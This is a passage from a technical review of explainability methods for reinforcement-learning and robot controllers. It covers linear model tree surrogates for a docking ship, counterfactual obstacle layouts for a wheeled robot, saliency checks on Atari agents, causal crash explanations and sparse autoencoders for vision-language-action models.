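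The experiments cover only agents that choose from a list of actions, while drones and robot arms take continuous commands. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to adapt to these, but see continuous states as the harder problem because a log of past states covers them only sparsely. In their argument about sensor readings, Yeh and colleagues prove that a masked network trained on a finite set of records, if it is flexible enough, gives the same answer as averaging over exactly matching records. In Mastermind many states share the same clues, so the average is informative. In a drone's flight log almost no two records match, so a network that fitted the log perfectly would give every sensor an equal share. A useful explanation would then depend on the network smoothing over similar records. Researchers would have to test whether it does this correctly, using a simulated drone whose use of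 the wind is known.

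## A docking ship explained by a simpler copy of its controller

KernelSHAP must run a policy many times to explain one command. An approach that needs less computation is to build a simple copy of the policy once, called a surrogate model, and take every explanation from the copy. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated ship. The surrogate runs beside the neural network that steers the ship, receives the same inputs, and shows how much each input contributed to each thruster command. These explanations describe the copy, so they are true of the network only if it depends on its inputs in the same way.

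### A harbour without wind or current

The ship sails in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. Two thrusters at the stern can turn, and a third at the bow pushes sideways. The policy sets five commands: the force (−70 to 100 kilonewtons) and angle (−90 to 90 degrees) of each stern thruster, and the force of the bow thruster (−50 to 50 kilonewtons). It was trained by reinforcement learning to bring the ship from up to 400 metres away to a fixed point at the quay and keep it there.

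Its nine inputs are the forward and sideways distances to that point, the heading error, the forward and sideways speeds, the turning rate, the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, and a collision flag. The quay counts as an obstacle. The simulator supplies exact values for all nine, so none of them is a hidden factor.

The inputs do not include wind or current, and no external forces act on the simulated ship. Gjærum and colleagues point out that such disturbances matter most at low speed, which is how a ship moves near a quay. A later master's thesis on a similar agent, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), also leaves currents, wind and moving obstacles to future work. The explanations can therefore attribute a command to the quay, but they have not been tested with wind or current.

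### Growing a linear model tree

A decision tree sorts situations with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the sideways distance to the berth less than 20 metres?" In a *linear model tree*, each final group, or leaf, has a linear function for each command. Building one takes these steps:

1. Run the network from many starting points, and record its inputs and commands.
2. Try many thresholds on each input. For each threshold, fit one linear function to the records below it and another to those above it, and add up the squared errors.
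3. Split the records at the threshold with the smallest total error.
4. Repeat this within the resulting groups until the tree has the permitted number of leaves or the groups get too small.

The limit is on the number of leaves, not depth, so the tree can have many splits near the quay and few in open water. The search takes the best split at each step, so it can miss a good split that only becomes available after a poor one. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, so Gjærum and colleagues use some randomness in the thresholds instead, which produces a different tree on each run.

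Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, describe the first version of the tree, which had 681 leaves. They repeatedly let the tree steer and collected more data from the runs that ended badly. The later paper dropped this slow process and fixed the order in which the tree splits on its inputs: first the position and heading relative to the berth, then the obstacle inputs, then the speeds. With this order, a tree with 50 leaves took 118 seconds to build instead of 171.

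Pruning can also improve such trees. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard (2024) found that cutting back a related kind of tree after building it brought its predictions of future reward closer to those of the agent it copied.

### Reading one leaf

An input's contribution to a command is its coefficient in the active leaf times its current value. Gjærum and colleagues turn the contributions into shares:

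I_i = w_i x_i / Σ_j |w_j x_j|

Take a made-up leaf for the bow thruster, with the force in kilonewtons:

force = 1 · (sideways distance to berth) − 40 · (sideways speed) + 1 · (distance to quay) + 6

The ship is 6 metres from the berth and 4 metres from the quay, and is moving towards the berth at 0.3 metres per second. The contributions are 6 from the distance to the berth, −12 from the speed and 4 from the distance to the quay. Adding the constant, 6, gives a force of 6 − 12 + 4 + 6 = 4 kilonewtons towards the berth. The shares are 27%, −55% and 18%.

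The shares leave out the constant, which here determines the thruster's direction. The three contributions add up to −2, a push away from the berth, but the constant outweighs them and the thruster pushes towards it. If a leaf has only a constant, there are no shares to report.

The shares also leave out the tests that led to the leaf. Suppose the tree tested whether the quay was within 10 metres, and a greater distance would have led to a leaf with full thrust. The quay then had a large effect on the command, but its share is still 18%. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge both omissions.

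Another problem is that an input with a value of zero always gets a zero share of the importance. On one recorded run, the ship reached the berth after about 750 steps, and the tree then gave most of the importance to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas defend this as correct because these inputs were changing while the distance to the berth was almost constant. They also argue that the network is one-to-one, but no continuous function from nine inputs to five outputs can be. A simpler explanation is that the distance to the berth was close to zero, so its contribution was too, whatever its coefficient. If a current then pushed the ship 2 metres off the berth, the made-up leaf would change its command by 2 kilonewtons in response to an input that had just ranked last.

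### SHAP and LIME on the same ship

SHAP and the tree's method can correctly assign different shares to the same input of the same linear function, because SHAP measures the input from its average in the background data and the tree's method measures it from zero. Suppose the leaf above were the whole controller and the average sideways distance to the berth were 10 metres. SHAP would assign the present 6 metres a share of 1 · (6 − 10) = −4 kilonewtons, while the tree's method would assign it +6 kilonewtons, measured from a ship already at the berth.

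For each explanation, *LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates random variations of the current inputs, runs the network on each, and fits a new linear function to the results, giving the closest variations the most weight. This function resembles a single leaf of the tree, but the tree learns its leaves in advance from situations that the ship really met. LIME's variations can include impossible situations, such as a ship 2 metres from its berth at the quay with no obstacle within 200 metres. Its explanations also vary with the random sample. On a series of benchmark tasks, *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* confirmed that LIME's results tend to be neither coherent nor stable.

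Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021), in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, applied KernelSHAP, LIME and linear model trees to the docking agent and discussed which suits it. The closest thing to a direct check is on a different task, path following, where Carbone reports in a master's thesis that a tree's contributions "appear comparable" to those from SHAP. This is mildly reassuring, but the two methods could agree and both be wrong about the network.

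The tree's clear advantage is speed. Gjærum and colleagues say it can explain commands in real time. They give no time per explanation, but the operation counts support their claim. Their tree with 312 leaves needs at most 12 comparisons and about 40 multiplications. One run of the network takes about 166,000 multiplications, and an exact SHAP calculation with nine inputs and 100 background records needs up to 51,200 runs.

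### One display for developers and another for the crew

Gjærum and colleagues designed two displays for these attributions. Developers work in a simulator without time pressure, so their display plots every attribution, input and command over a whole run. A shaded band marks the difference between the network's command and the tree's.

A ship's operator has to decide within seconds whether to intervene, while also watching other instruments. The display shows the thruster forces on a picture of the ship and combines the attributions into four bars, for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. Each bar's height is the sum of the absolute shares over all five commands.

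That sum drops the signs, so an operator can't tell whether the obstacle increased or reduced the thrust. It also gives every command equal weight, because the absolute shares for each command add up to 1. If a stern thruster is idle, its angle has no effect on the ship, but the shares for that angle still make up a fifth of the total.

The developer's shaded band would help the operator too, because it shows when not to rely on the bars. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas suggest that a large difference between the tree and the network could raise an alarm for an overseer. Nobody tested either display on its intended users. Gjærum and colleagues say that such an evaluation should follow, but the summary of Gjærum's later doctoral thesis on the method (2023) still presents the two displays as suggestions.

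### How closely the trees copy the network

The fixed order of questions made the trees both smaller and more accurate. The table gives the average absolute error against the network's commands:

| Tree | Leaves | Greatest depth | Force of a stern thruster | Angle of the same thruster | Force of the bow thruster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free order | 467 | 16 | 11.85 kN | 7.9° | 3.84 kN |
| Fixed order, small | 100 | 11 | 4.57 kN | 3.4° | 1.77 kN |
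| Fixed order, large | 312 | 12 | 3.55 kN | 2.5° | 1.30 kN |

The average error of 3.55 kilonewtons is about 2% of the thruster's range, but the standard deviation is 7.78 kilonewtons. If the errors followed a bell curve, that standard deviation would go with an average error of about 6.2 kilonewtons. The tree must therefore be very close most of the time and far off occasionally, and the average doesn't show when the large errors occur.

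Errors in single commands can also overstate or understate the effect on the ship. A wrong angle on an idle thruster is harmless, while small errors on all three thrusters can add up to a large error in the total force. Gjærum and colleagues therefore compared the total forces as well, and found them very similar apart from some abrupt changes. They also let the trees steer the ship in two difficult scenarios where the network docked successfully. The captions label every tree's run as a failure, but according to the text, the two trees with a fixed order completed one of the dockings.

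The first tree failed about 3% more often than the network. In most of those extra failures, the ship moved similarly under both controllers until the end, so Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas still consider the explanations useful. They also found that the tree and the network differed most in runs where the network failed. The tree is therefore least reliable for explaining the network's failures, which is a serious weakness for anyone investigating an accident.

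### The same commands for different reasons

All of these tests compare the two controllers' actions, so even a perfect score would not show whether those actions depend on the inputs in the same way. Near the quay, the sideways distance to the berth, y, and the distance to the nearest obstacle, d, shrink together. Suppose they are equal in every record that reaches a certain leaf. If the network's command there is 2d, then 2d, 2y, y + d and 10y − 8d all fit the records perfectly. At 5 metres each function gives 10 kilonewtons, but in 2d all of it comes from the obstacle distance, in 2y all of it comes from the berth distance, and in 10y − 8d the berth distance contributes 50 and the obstacle distance −40. The difference would matter if another boat lay between the ship and its berth, because y and d would no longer be equal.

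The fixed order of questions raises a similar doubt. Gjærum and colleagues required the tree to test position before obstacles because this matches the logic of ships' guidance systems. The order improved the fit, but because they imposed it, it is not evidence that the network gives priority to position.

An experimenter could test the reasons directly, because the network can be run on any input. The test would change the obstacle distance by a metre, hold the other inputs constant, and compare the change in the network's command with the change the leaf predicts. In the example above, this would distinguish 2d from 2y. Gjærum and colleagues don't report such a test. Some of the altered inputs would be unrealistic, as with masking, though changing a distance by one metre is much milder than removing an input.

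### Jumps between leaves

The docking network's commands vary continuously with its inputs, but a tree's commands can jump when the ship crosses a threshold and another linear function takes over. If the leaves on either side give 10 and 30 kilonewtons at the same point, at least one of them must be wrong by 10 kilonewtons or more, because the network has only one value there. The attributions can jump too, so an operator could see the main reason for a command switch from the berth to the obstacle when little had changed in the network. If the tree were steering, small measurement errors could move the ship's measured position back and forth across the threshold and make the thruster alternate between the two forces.

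Some jumps reflect what the policy really does. *ORCAID* is a newer method for building surrogates, and Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, print one of its models for a standard task in which a motor has to swing up a pendulum. The inputs are the cosine x and sine y of the pendulum's angle and its rotation speed ω, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the pendulum hangs down, two of the model's four regions apply:

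- if 0.24y + 0.97ω ≥ 0.60, torque = 3.47 − 1.11x − 1.04y − 1.41ω
- otherwise, torque = 2.54x − 1.05y − 1.55

Straight down means x = 0 and y = 0.5, and ω = 0.5 means standing still. At ω = 0.50 the torque is 2.2, and at ω = 0.49 it is −2.1. The motor's limits are 2 and −2, so a tiny change in speed switches the motor from full power in one direction to full power in the other. This is a sensible way to build up a swing, because the motor pushes in whichever direction the pendulum is already moving. But if the surrogate slightly misplaced the speed at which the torque reverses, it would push at full power in the wrong direction at speeds between the true reversal point and the misplaced one.

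Average error is therefore a poor measure of how well a copy controls a machine. In another ORCAID experiment, the task was to balance two jointed rods on a moving cart. The copies made by ORCAID and by Cubist, an older rule-learning program, had the same average squared error against the network, but ORCAID's copy earned 103% of the network's reward and Cubist's earned 69%. Small errors can topple the rods, and each error also takes the copy into situations that the network would have avoided.

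Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, respond by training the copy to be most accurate where the choice of action matters most. They measure how much the choice matters with the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected future reward from following the policy in that state. A small change in thrust has a large effect on the advantage just before the quay and almost none in open water.

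They support the method with a lower bound on how the copy's total reward J compares with the original's:

J_copy − J_original ≥ (average advantage of the copy's actions) − γ / (2(1 − γ)³) · D²

D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000. If D is only 0.02, the bound allows a loss of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100 when the reward is at most 1 per step. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee, but it is a reason to train on both terms.

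Training on the advantage also makes the copy a less reliable guide to the original policy, because it encourages actions that earn more reward even where the original chose something worse. That helps if the copy will replace the original, but an engineer who wants to know why the original hit the quay needs a copy that reproduces its mistakes.

### Letting the copy take over

Gjærum and colleagues recommend letting the tree steer the ship if it is accurate enough. The attributions would then be certain to be correct, because there would be no separate network that might compute its actions differently. The explanation would be intrinsic instead of post-hoc. A display would still have to show the constant and the path through the tree, but both would be parts of the controller.

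The docking trees are not good enough for this yet, because the network docks more reliably. Carbone found that a tree could replace the path-following network with slightly worse performance. Deeper trees were closer to the network but harder to read. The docking tree with 312 leaves has about 14,000 coefficients, compared with 166,000 in the network, and Gjærum and colleagues concede that nobody could understand any of their trees as a whole. A person could still follow a single decision through its 12 or fewer questions.

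Results for other machines are more encouraging. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, copied policies for four gaits of a simulated A1 robot into three kinds of model. The first is a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The second is a sum of separate curves, one for each input and some for pairs of inputs, so it could represent an interaction like the toy drone's. The third is a mathematical formula. During training, the copy controlled the robot part of the time while the original network supplied the correct actions, much as ANYmal's teacher did for its student.

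The trees and the curves matched the network's commands with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, and when either controlled the robot alone, it walked at least as well as it did with the network. The formulas had an R² of 0.66 to 0.73 and kept the robot walking for no more than a couple of strides. An R² of 0.7 was far too low for walking, though it might seem acceptable in a summary of a policy.

For the walking gait, the sum of trees earned over 10% more reward than the network. It must therefore act differently from the network in some situations, which is a reason for caution when using it to explain the network's actions, even though the higher reward makes it a promising replacement.

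ORCAID produces much smaller models. Each of its questions compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, so one question can follow a diagonal boundary that an ordinary tree would have to approximate with a staircase. It then merges neighbouring leaves if a single linear function fits them nearly as well. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested it on nine simulated tasks. The table shows how much of the network's reward each copy kept, with the size of the copy (roughly, the number of terms a reader would have to take in) in brackets:

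| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Ordinary decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 92% (59) | 95% (250) | 93% (1,625) |
| Balancing two rods on a cart | 103% (146) | 69% (1,595) | 5% (4,147) |
| Hopping on one leg | 89% (720) | 86% (850) | 17% (4,238) |
| HalfCheetah | 78% (3,215) | 85% (7,500) | 47% (6,032) |

For the simpler tasks, a person could read ORCAID's copy and perhaps use it in place of the network. But on HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs and six commands, the copy lost over a fifth of the reward and still had more than 3,000 terms.

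Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the copies to look for weaknesses in the original policies. They took a rule for when a simulated swimmer was bent one way, mirrored it, and applied it when the swimmer was bent the other way. Mirrored rules raised the swimmer's reward in 61% of attempts, by up to 4.2%, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the symmetry of the swimmer's body. A copy can be useful in this way even if it arrives at actions differently from the network, because the swimmer's reward shows whether the new rule is better.

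Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate the readability of the copies using 15 questions. The ratings were higher for ORCAID than for ordinary trees on most tasks, but were split on hopping and HalfCheetah. A survey of people is left to future work, so the evidence that engineers would find ORCAID's copies easier to understand is still indirect.

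## A wheeled robot and hypothetical obstacles

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a changed situation in which the policy would have acted differently, such as "the robot would have reversed if there had been a box in front of it". An engineer can check this by putting a box there. Shapley values and the docking trees instead divide a command among the inputs.

Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, did so with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Its laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in 180 directions, two degrees apart. The policy receives these distances, along with the distance and direction to a goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate, each between −1 and 1. Remman and Lekkas trained the policy by reinforcement learning in randomly generated simulated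 rooms.

The robot measures its obstacles, so they are hidden factors only when they stand behind other objects. The policy has no memory, so for a given goal, the current scan alone determines the command. A search over possible scans therefore omits nothing that could affect the command.

### Searching for a layout that changes the command

The user first chooses a target range for each command. To ask why the robot didn't reverse, the user might specify a forward speed between −1 and 0 and a turning rate between −0.2 and 0.2. Ranges suit continuous commands because users rarely want to know what would produce one exact value, such as a speed of −0.37.

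A *genetic algorithm* then looks for obstacles that bring the commands into these ranges. It starts with 100 random layouts, keeps the best ones, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next 100, for up to 100 generations. Six numbers describe each obstacle: its shape (circle or rectangle), two for its position, its orientation, and two for its size. For each layout, the program traces the laser beams to the virtual obstacles, merges the resulting distances with the original scan, and runs the policy on the merged scan. The layout's score is

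score = −λ_y · Σ_k h_k − λ_p · (1/n) Σ_i |d_i − b_i|

where h_k is the amount by which command k misses its range, b is the original scan, d is the merged scan, and n is 180. If the target for the forward speed is −1 to 0 and the policy commands 0.3, then h is 0.3. The second term favours layouts that change the scan little. The program rejects any layout with an obstacle too close to the sensor.

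The program runs the policy itself rather than a copy, so the answer is certain to be right about the policy's next command for that scan. But it may not be the smallest change. In both tests in a real room, Remman and Lekkas set λ_p to zero, so any layout that produced the desired command got the top score, no matter how much it changed the room.

### Why the search edits obstacles

As an alternative, Remman and Lekkas tried changing the 180 distances directly with DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), an existing program that also uses a genetic algorithm. In their test scene, the robot had a wall on each side and the goal ahead, and they asked what would make it reverse. Their own method produced a plausible arrangement of obstacles, while DiCE produced a scan that looked like noise, even after they adjusted its settings to favour similarity to the original scan.

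Neighbouring laser beams usually hit the same object, so their readings change together. Suppose a wall is 3 metres away and an edit shortens one reading to 0.3 metres. At 0.3 metres, the beams on either side are only about 2 centimetres apart, so the edited scan shows a thin pole. A scan with dozens of such edits shows dozens of thin poles. Like many masked inputs, it is probably unlike anything in training, and the scene would be hard to build to check the policy's response. Searching over obstacles is also easier, because five obstacles take only 30 numbers to describe.

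Remman and Lekkas admit that the comparison may favour their method, since they designed it for laser scans and DiCE is a general tool.

### Boxes in a real room

In the first physical test, the room was empty and the goal was straight ahead. The researchers generated ten layouts that would make the robot reverse. The four they show all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. They put a cardboard box at the obstacle's position in one of these layouts, and the robot began by reversing, as predicted. Its turning commands were noisy, which they attribute to differences between the simulator and the real room.

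This is good and unusual evidence that the explanation holds outside the simulator, though only for one layout and one run. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, a 2026 paper on generating counterfactuals, describes such methods as applied only in simplified environments like Gridworld and Atari games, but this overlooks the TurtleBot3.

In the second test, the researchers tried to make the robot crash. They placed a large box in front of it, and the policy chose to reverse to the left. They then searched for layouts that would make it drive forward at 60% of full speed or more. One layout they found added more obstacles in front of the robot, which seemed illogical to them. They put a smaller box slightly to the right of the large one. The robot did move forward at first, but then shuffled back and forth, turned right and drove around both boxes.

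The prediction was correct for the first command but did not help predict the outcome. The search had required only a forward command, and after moving a short distance the robot received a new scan and chose a new command. Remman and Lekkas conclude that an action at one step may not predict what the robot does next, and they consider this a general limitation of counterfactual explanations for sequential decisions.

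The strange answer has a simpler explanation than a strange policy. In this test, each merged reading was the shorter of the original distance and the distance to the virtual obstacle:

d_i = min(b_i, c_i)

This rule can add obstacles but can't remove them, so the search couldn't find the natural answer to "what would make you drive forward?", which is "take the box away". A second merging rule in the same program comes closer to allowing removal because it lets a virtual obstacle replace whatever stood in front of it.

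The third case used only simulated scans and examined the policy's tendency to turn left. With a box 2.5 metres ahead, it turned left at nearly the maximum rate. The researchers generated 100 layouts that would make it turn right instead, and all of them had obstacles only on the left. They take this to mean that the policy turns left by default unless something is in the way. That description seems right, but it doesn't explain why the default is left. The cause presumably lies in training and can't be found by varying the obstacles.

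### Changing the scene to test claims about game players

Researchers had already tested explanations of simulated agents by changing the scene. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined saliency maps drawn over Atari game screens, which people had used to explain the behaviour of agents playing the games.

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the salient regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They ran a further experiment for only three of the claims. In one of these, they suspected that an agent had memorised its route through Ms. Pac-Man, so they added a pellet beside the route, and the agent did not eat it. Other claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

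Atrey and colleagues object to testing such claims by altering pixels. Blurring a patch of the screen creates an image that the game would never produce, much as DiCE creates scans that no normal room would produce. They instead used Toybox, a version of the games in which an experimenter can move the objects and let the program redraw the screen. They tested three claims:

- *The agent aims at tunnels.* In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The gap was bright on the saliency map. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not produce a mirrored map either.
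- *The agent uses the displayed score as a guide.* In Amidar, a maze game, the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, and they did so by different amounts. But the score stayed about as salient as in the normal game.
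- *The agent watches for enemies nearby.* Close enemies looked more salient to the researchers. They moved enemies towards and away from the player and found almost no effect on saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

The Breakout result shows that the gap's salience depends on its position. The researchers measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still sometimes aim at gaps. The agent may also have rarely encountered a wall with a gap on the other side.

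In Amidar, the saliency map highlighted the score, and changing the score did change how well the agent played. (Lu and colleagues suspected something similar of their Ms. Pac-Man agent.) But the map could not show how the agent used the score or how much its performance depended on it. This fits Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them.

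In recorded play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when close on the type of saliency map that blurs parts of the screen, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. The researchers report no correlation between distance and saliency in recorded play, which is roughly true for another type of map but not for this one. When the researchers themselves moved the enemies, a clear effect remained for only one of them, at −0.13. Something else that varies during play probably produced most of the correlation, although the experiment had fewer samples for the other four enemies and could have missed a weak effect.

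All three tests used the same standard training method, so the results don't show how often saliency maps mislead. Few other researchers have run such checks. Saulières lists 32 works on saliency maps and only five on counterfactual states. A 2025 study of how agents' attention develops, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the complaint that researchers rarely test their interpretations by experiment.

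Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, go further and argue that nobody can verify an explanation without knowing how the system works. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that matches a reference version exactly on 64 games and also provides gradients. Researchers can now try explanation methods on a complex machine whose every step is known. This knowledge covers the console but not the network that plays on it, so claims about a particular agent still need experiments like those in Toybox.

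### Obstacles that suffice for a crash and obstacles that it needs

The failed attempt to crash the TurtleBot3 suggests rerunning the whole drive after each change to the scene, not just the next command. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) do this with simulated cars in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. Their method starts from a crash on a track with obstacles, removes some of them, and lets the neural controller drive again.

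Let V be the set of all obstacles, and let F(S) be 1 if the car crashes at the same obstacle when only the obstacles in S are on the track, and 0 otherwise.

- A *sufficient explanation* is a set S with F(S) = 1, such that no smaller set within S also reproduces the crash.
- A *necessary explanation* is a set N with F(V∖N) = 0, such that removing only part of N would not prevent the crash.

In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation because they are enough to reproduce this crash on an otherwise empty track, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so they form a necessary explanation, although they alone would not cause the crash. Sufficient explanations help reproduce a failure, for instance to create more test cases, and necessary explanations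 help prevent it.

Removing at least one obstacle from every sufficient set always prevents the crash, because the remaining obstacles can't contain a sufficient set. But removing fewer may also work, since a remaining obstacle can cause the car to take a safer path. One therefore can't simply derive the necessary explanations from the sufficient ones.

The definition is awkward for anyone who wants to prevent accidents. If the car avoids obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 9, the removed obstacles still count as a necessary explanation because the original crash did not recur.

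### The number of simulated drives

With 19 obstacles there are 524,288 possible sets, and testing each one takes a simulated drive. Yaacov and colleagues reduce the work by first estimating each obstacle's *responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. If obstacles 1 and 3 must both be removed to prevent the crash, each has a responsibility of ½. The program estimates these values from 50 random removals, removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash disappears, and then looks for a smaller set among those it removed.

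They tested this on 12 tracks in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator, and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed one. Each track had 100 crashes, with 15 to 19 obstacles. The obstacle that the car hit had to stay, since removing it would be a trivial answer. The comparison was with an exhaustive search that tries small sets first. These three tracks show the range of results, in simulated drives per explanation:

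| Track | 15 obstacles: exhaustive | 15 obstacles: guided | 19 obstacles: exhaustive | 19 obstacles: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, straight and curved segments, long and wide | 161 | 66 | 339 | 138 |
| LiteRacer, sine-shaped, short and narrow | 442 | 161 | 2,816 | 2,076 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 437 | 343 | 340 | 324 |

The guided search needed fewer drives on every track, but on some the saving was too small to matter.

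A second experiment used necessary explanations to generate counterfactuals. The program spent a third of its drives finding necessary explanations and the rest moving only the obstacles in them. One baseline was DeCaF, which learns from simulated successes and failures where to look for a safe scene, and the other was a random search. With 100 drives and 19 obstacles, they avoided the original crash in these shares of the MetaDrive cases:

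| Track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Straight | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| Mixed | 80% | 45% | 50% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 crashes, but the methods ranked similarly with other numbers of obstacles. In LiteRacer, random search always succeeded, so the causal method could improve on it only by changing the scene less, which it did in almost every setting. On the short, narrow sine-shaped track with 19 obstacles and 400 drives, its scenes differed from the original by an average distance of 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. Some of this gain may come simply from moving fewer obstacles, which could be tested with a random search limited to one or two obstacles.

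These explanations are about the controller and the car together. If the crash disappears without obstacle 3, the controller may have reacted to that obstacle directly, or the obstacle may have put the car in a position from which any controller would have crashed. The TurtleBot3 method, in contrast, isolates the policy's response to a scan but can't predict where the robot will end up.

### Moving obstacles and changing actions

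Removing an obstacle is a crude intervention, since moving it slightly might have changed the outcome. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore define responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the smallest total displacement that changes the outcome and involves that obstacle. In one case, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the crash, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the old definition. Under the new one, their values ranged from 0.36 (a displacement of 1.78) to 0.90 (a displacement of 0.11). The three obstacles that could reproduce the crash by themselves had the highest values.

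Another kind of counterfactual keeps the environment the same and changes what the agent does. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that would have earned more reward while staying close to the original sequence. Their distance is

D = Σ_t |a_t − a′_t| / (|a_t| + δ)

where a is the original action, a′ is the new one, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In their example, a simulated diabetes patient's insulin doses over an hour earned a reward of 12.8, and a changed plan earned 13.7 with D = 1.13. Spread evenly over 20 doses, that would be a change of about 6% in each.

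To find such sequences, they train a new policy that receives the usual reward minus a penalty proportional to D. In a simulated moon landing, the new policy found a better sequence for 81% of the test cases, compared with 61% when they reran the original policy. An engineer could learn from these sequences how the lander should have flown. They don't explain why the original policy flew as it did, because they come from a different policy and no external factor has changed.

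### Several correct answers

Many different rooms would make the TurtleBot3 reverse, and a crash can have several sufficient explanations, so someone given only one may take it for the only cause. *BXRL*, a 2026 paper on explaining agents' behaviour, gives the same warning about searching for the smallest change to a policy, because searches from different starting points can find different, equally small changes.

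Generating many layouts and looking for what they share is reasonable. All 100 layouts for a right turn had obstacles only on the left, which is far more informative than any single layout. This doesn't prove that no other kind of layout would work, because a genetic algorithm tends to return to the kinds of solution that are easiest to find. A more direct check would be to run the policy with an obstacle on the right, at many positions and sizes.

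### Why wind is harder to set than a box

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), which introduced sufficient explanations for crashes, divides an environment into elements and parameters. Elements, such as obstacles, are optional and local. Parameters, such as gravity or the shape of the track, act everywhere and have no neutral value that would remove them. The method keeps all parameters fixed, so every explanation implicitly includes them.

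Wind acts everywhere, like a parameter, but it has a neutral value, calm air. Elimelech and colleagues argue that changing a parameter may change the type of failure, so the result would no longer explain the original event. This seems wrong for wind, since an accident investigator would ask whether the drone would have crashed in calm air.

In a real room, a box stays where someone puts it, and a tape measure is enough to check its position. But air from a fan swirls, varies from place to place and changes when the drone's rotors disturb it, so no two runs have quite the same wind. An experimenter can compare many repeated flights, but can't pair one flight with another that matches it exactly.

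Even in simulation, a hidden factor takes longer to test if the robot can't sense it directly. A layout of boxes immediately determines the TurtleBot3's scan. But a drone without a wind sensor has to infer the wind from its recent motion, so the program has to simulate the last several seconds of flight again for each candidate wind. If the drone uses six seconds of motion, 100 generations of 100 candidates would take almost 17 hours of simulated flight.

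## Robots run by vision-language-action models, explained by internal features

Experimenters can change the numbers inside a robot's controller even when they can't easily change the wind around the robot. Several studies from 2026 do this with *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the black bowl on the plate", and output commands for a robot arm.

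Vision-language-action models start from a network that can already process images and text, and they learn to control robots mainly by imitating the commands in recorded demonstrations. A final round of this training, called supervised fine-tuning, usually adapts the model to one robot or set of tasks. Most of these models never learn from a reward, so studying them is more useful for testing explanation methods than for understanding reinforcement learning.

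Two models, OpenVLA and π0.5, appear in most of the studies. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and writes each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. π0.5 has a backbone that processes images and text, and a smaller network, the action expert, that refines random noise into a short sequence of continuous commands. The usual test is LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. The model has to work out the objects' positions, but these are not truly hidden because the objects are visible to the camera. A cup's weight would be hidden, and because OpenVLA receives only the current image, weight could affect its actions only through visible signs such as a sagging arm.

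### Rewriting activations as features

One layer of OpenVLA describes each image patch or word with 4,096 numbers. Few of them mean anything on their own, probably because the network represents more quantities than it has numbers and spreads each quantity over many of them. This is called *superposition*, and a *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo it. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use a standard version. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of features, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

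f(x) = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = b′ + Σ_i α_i u_i, with α_i = γ_i f_i(x)

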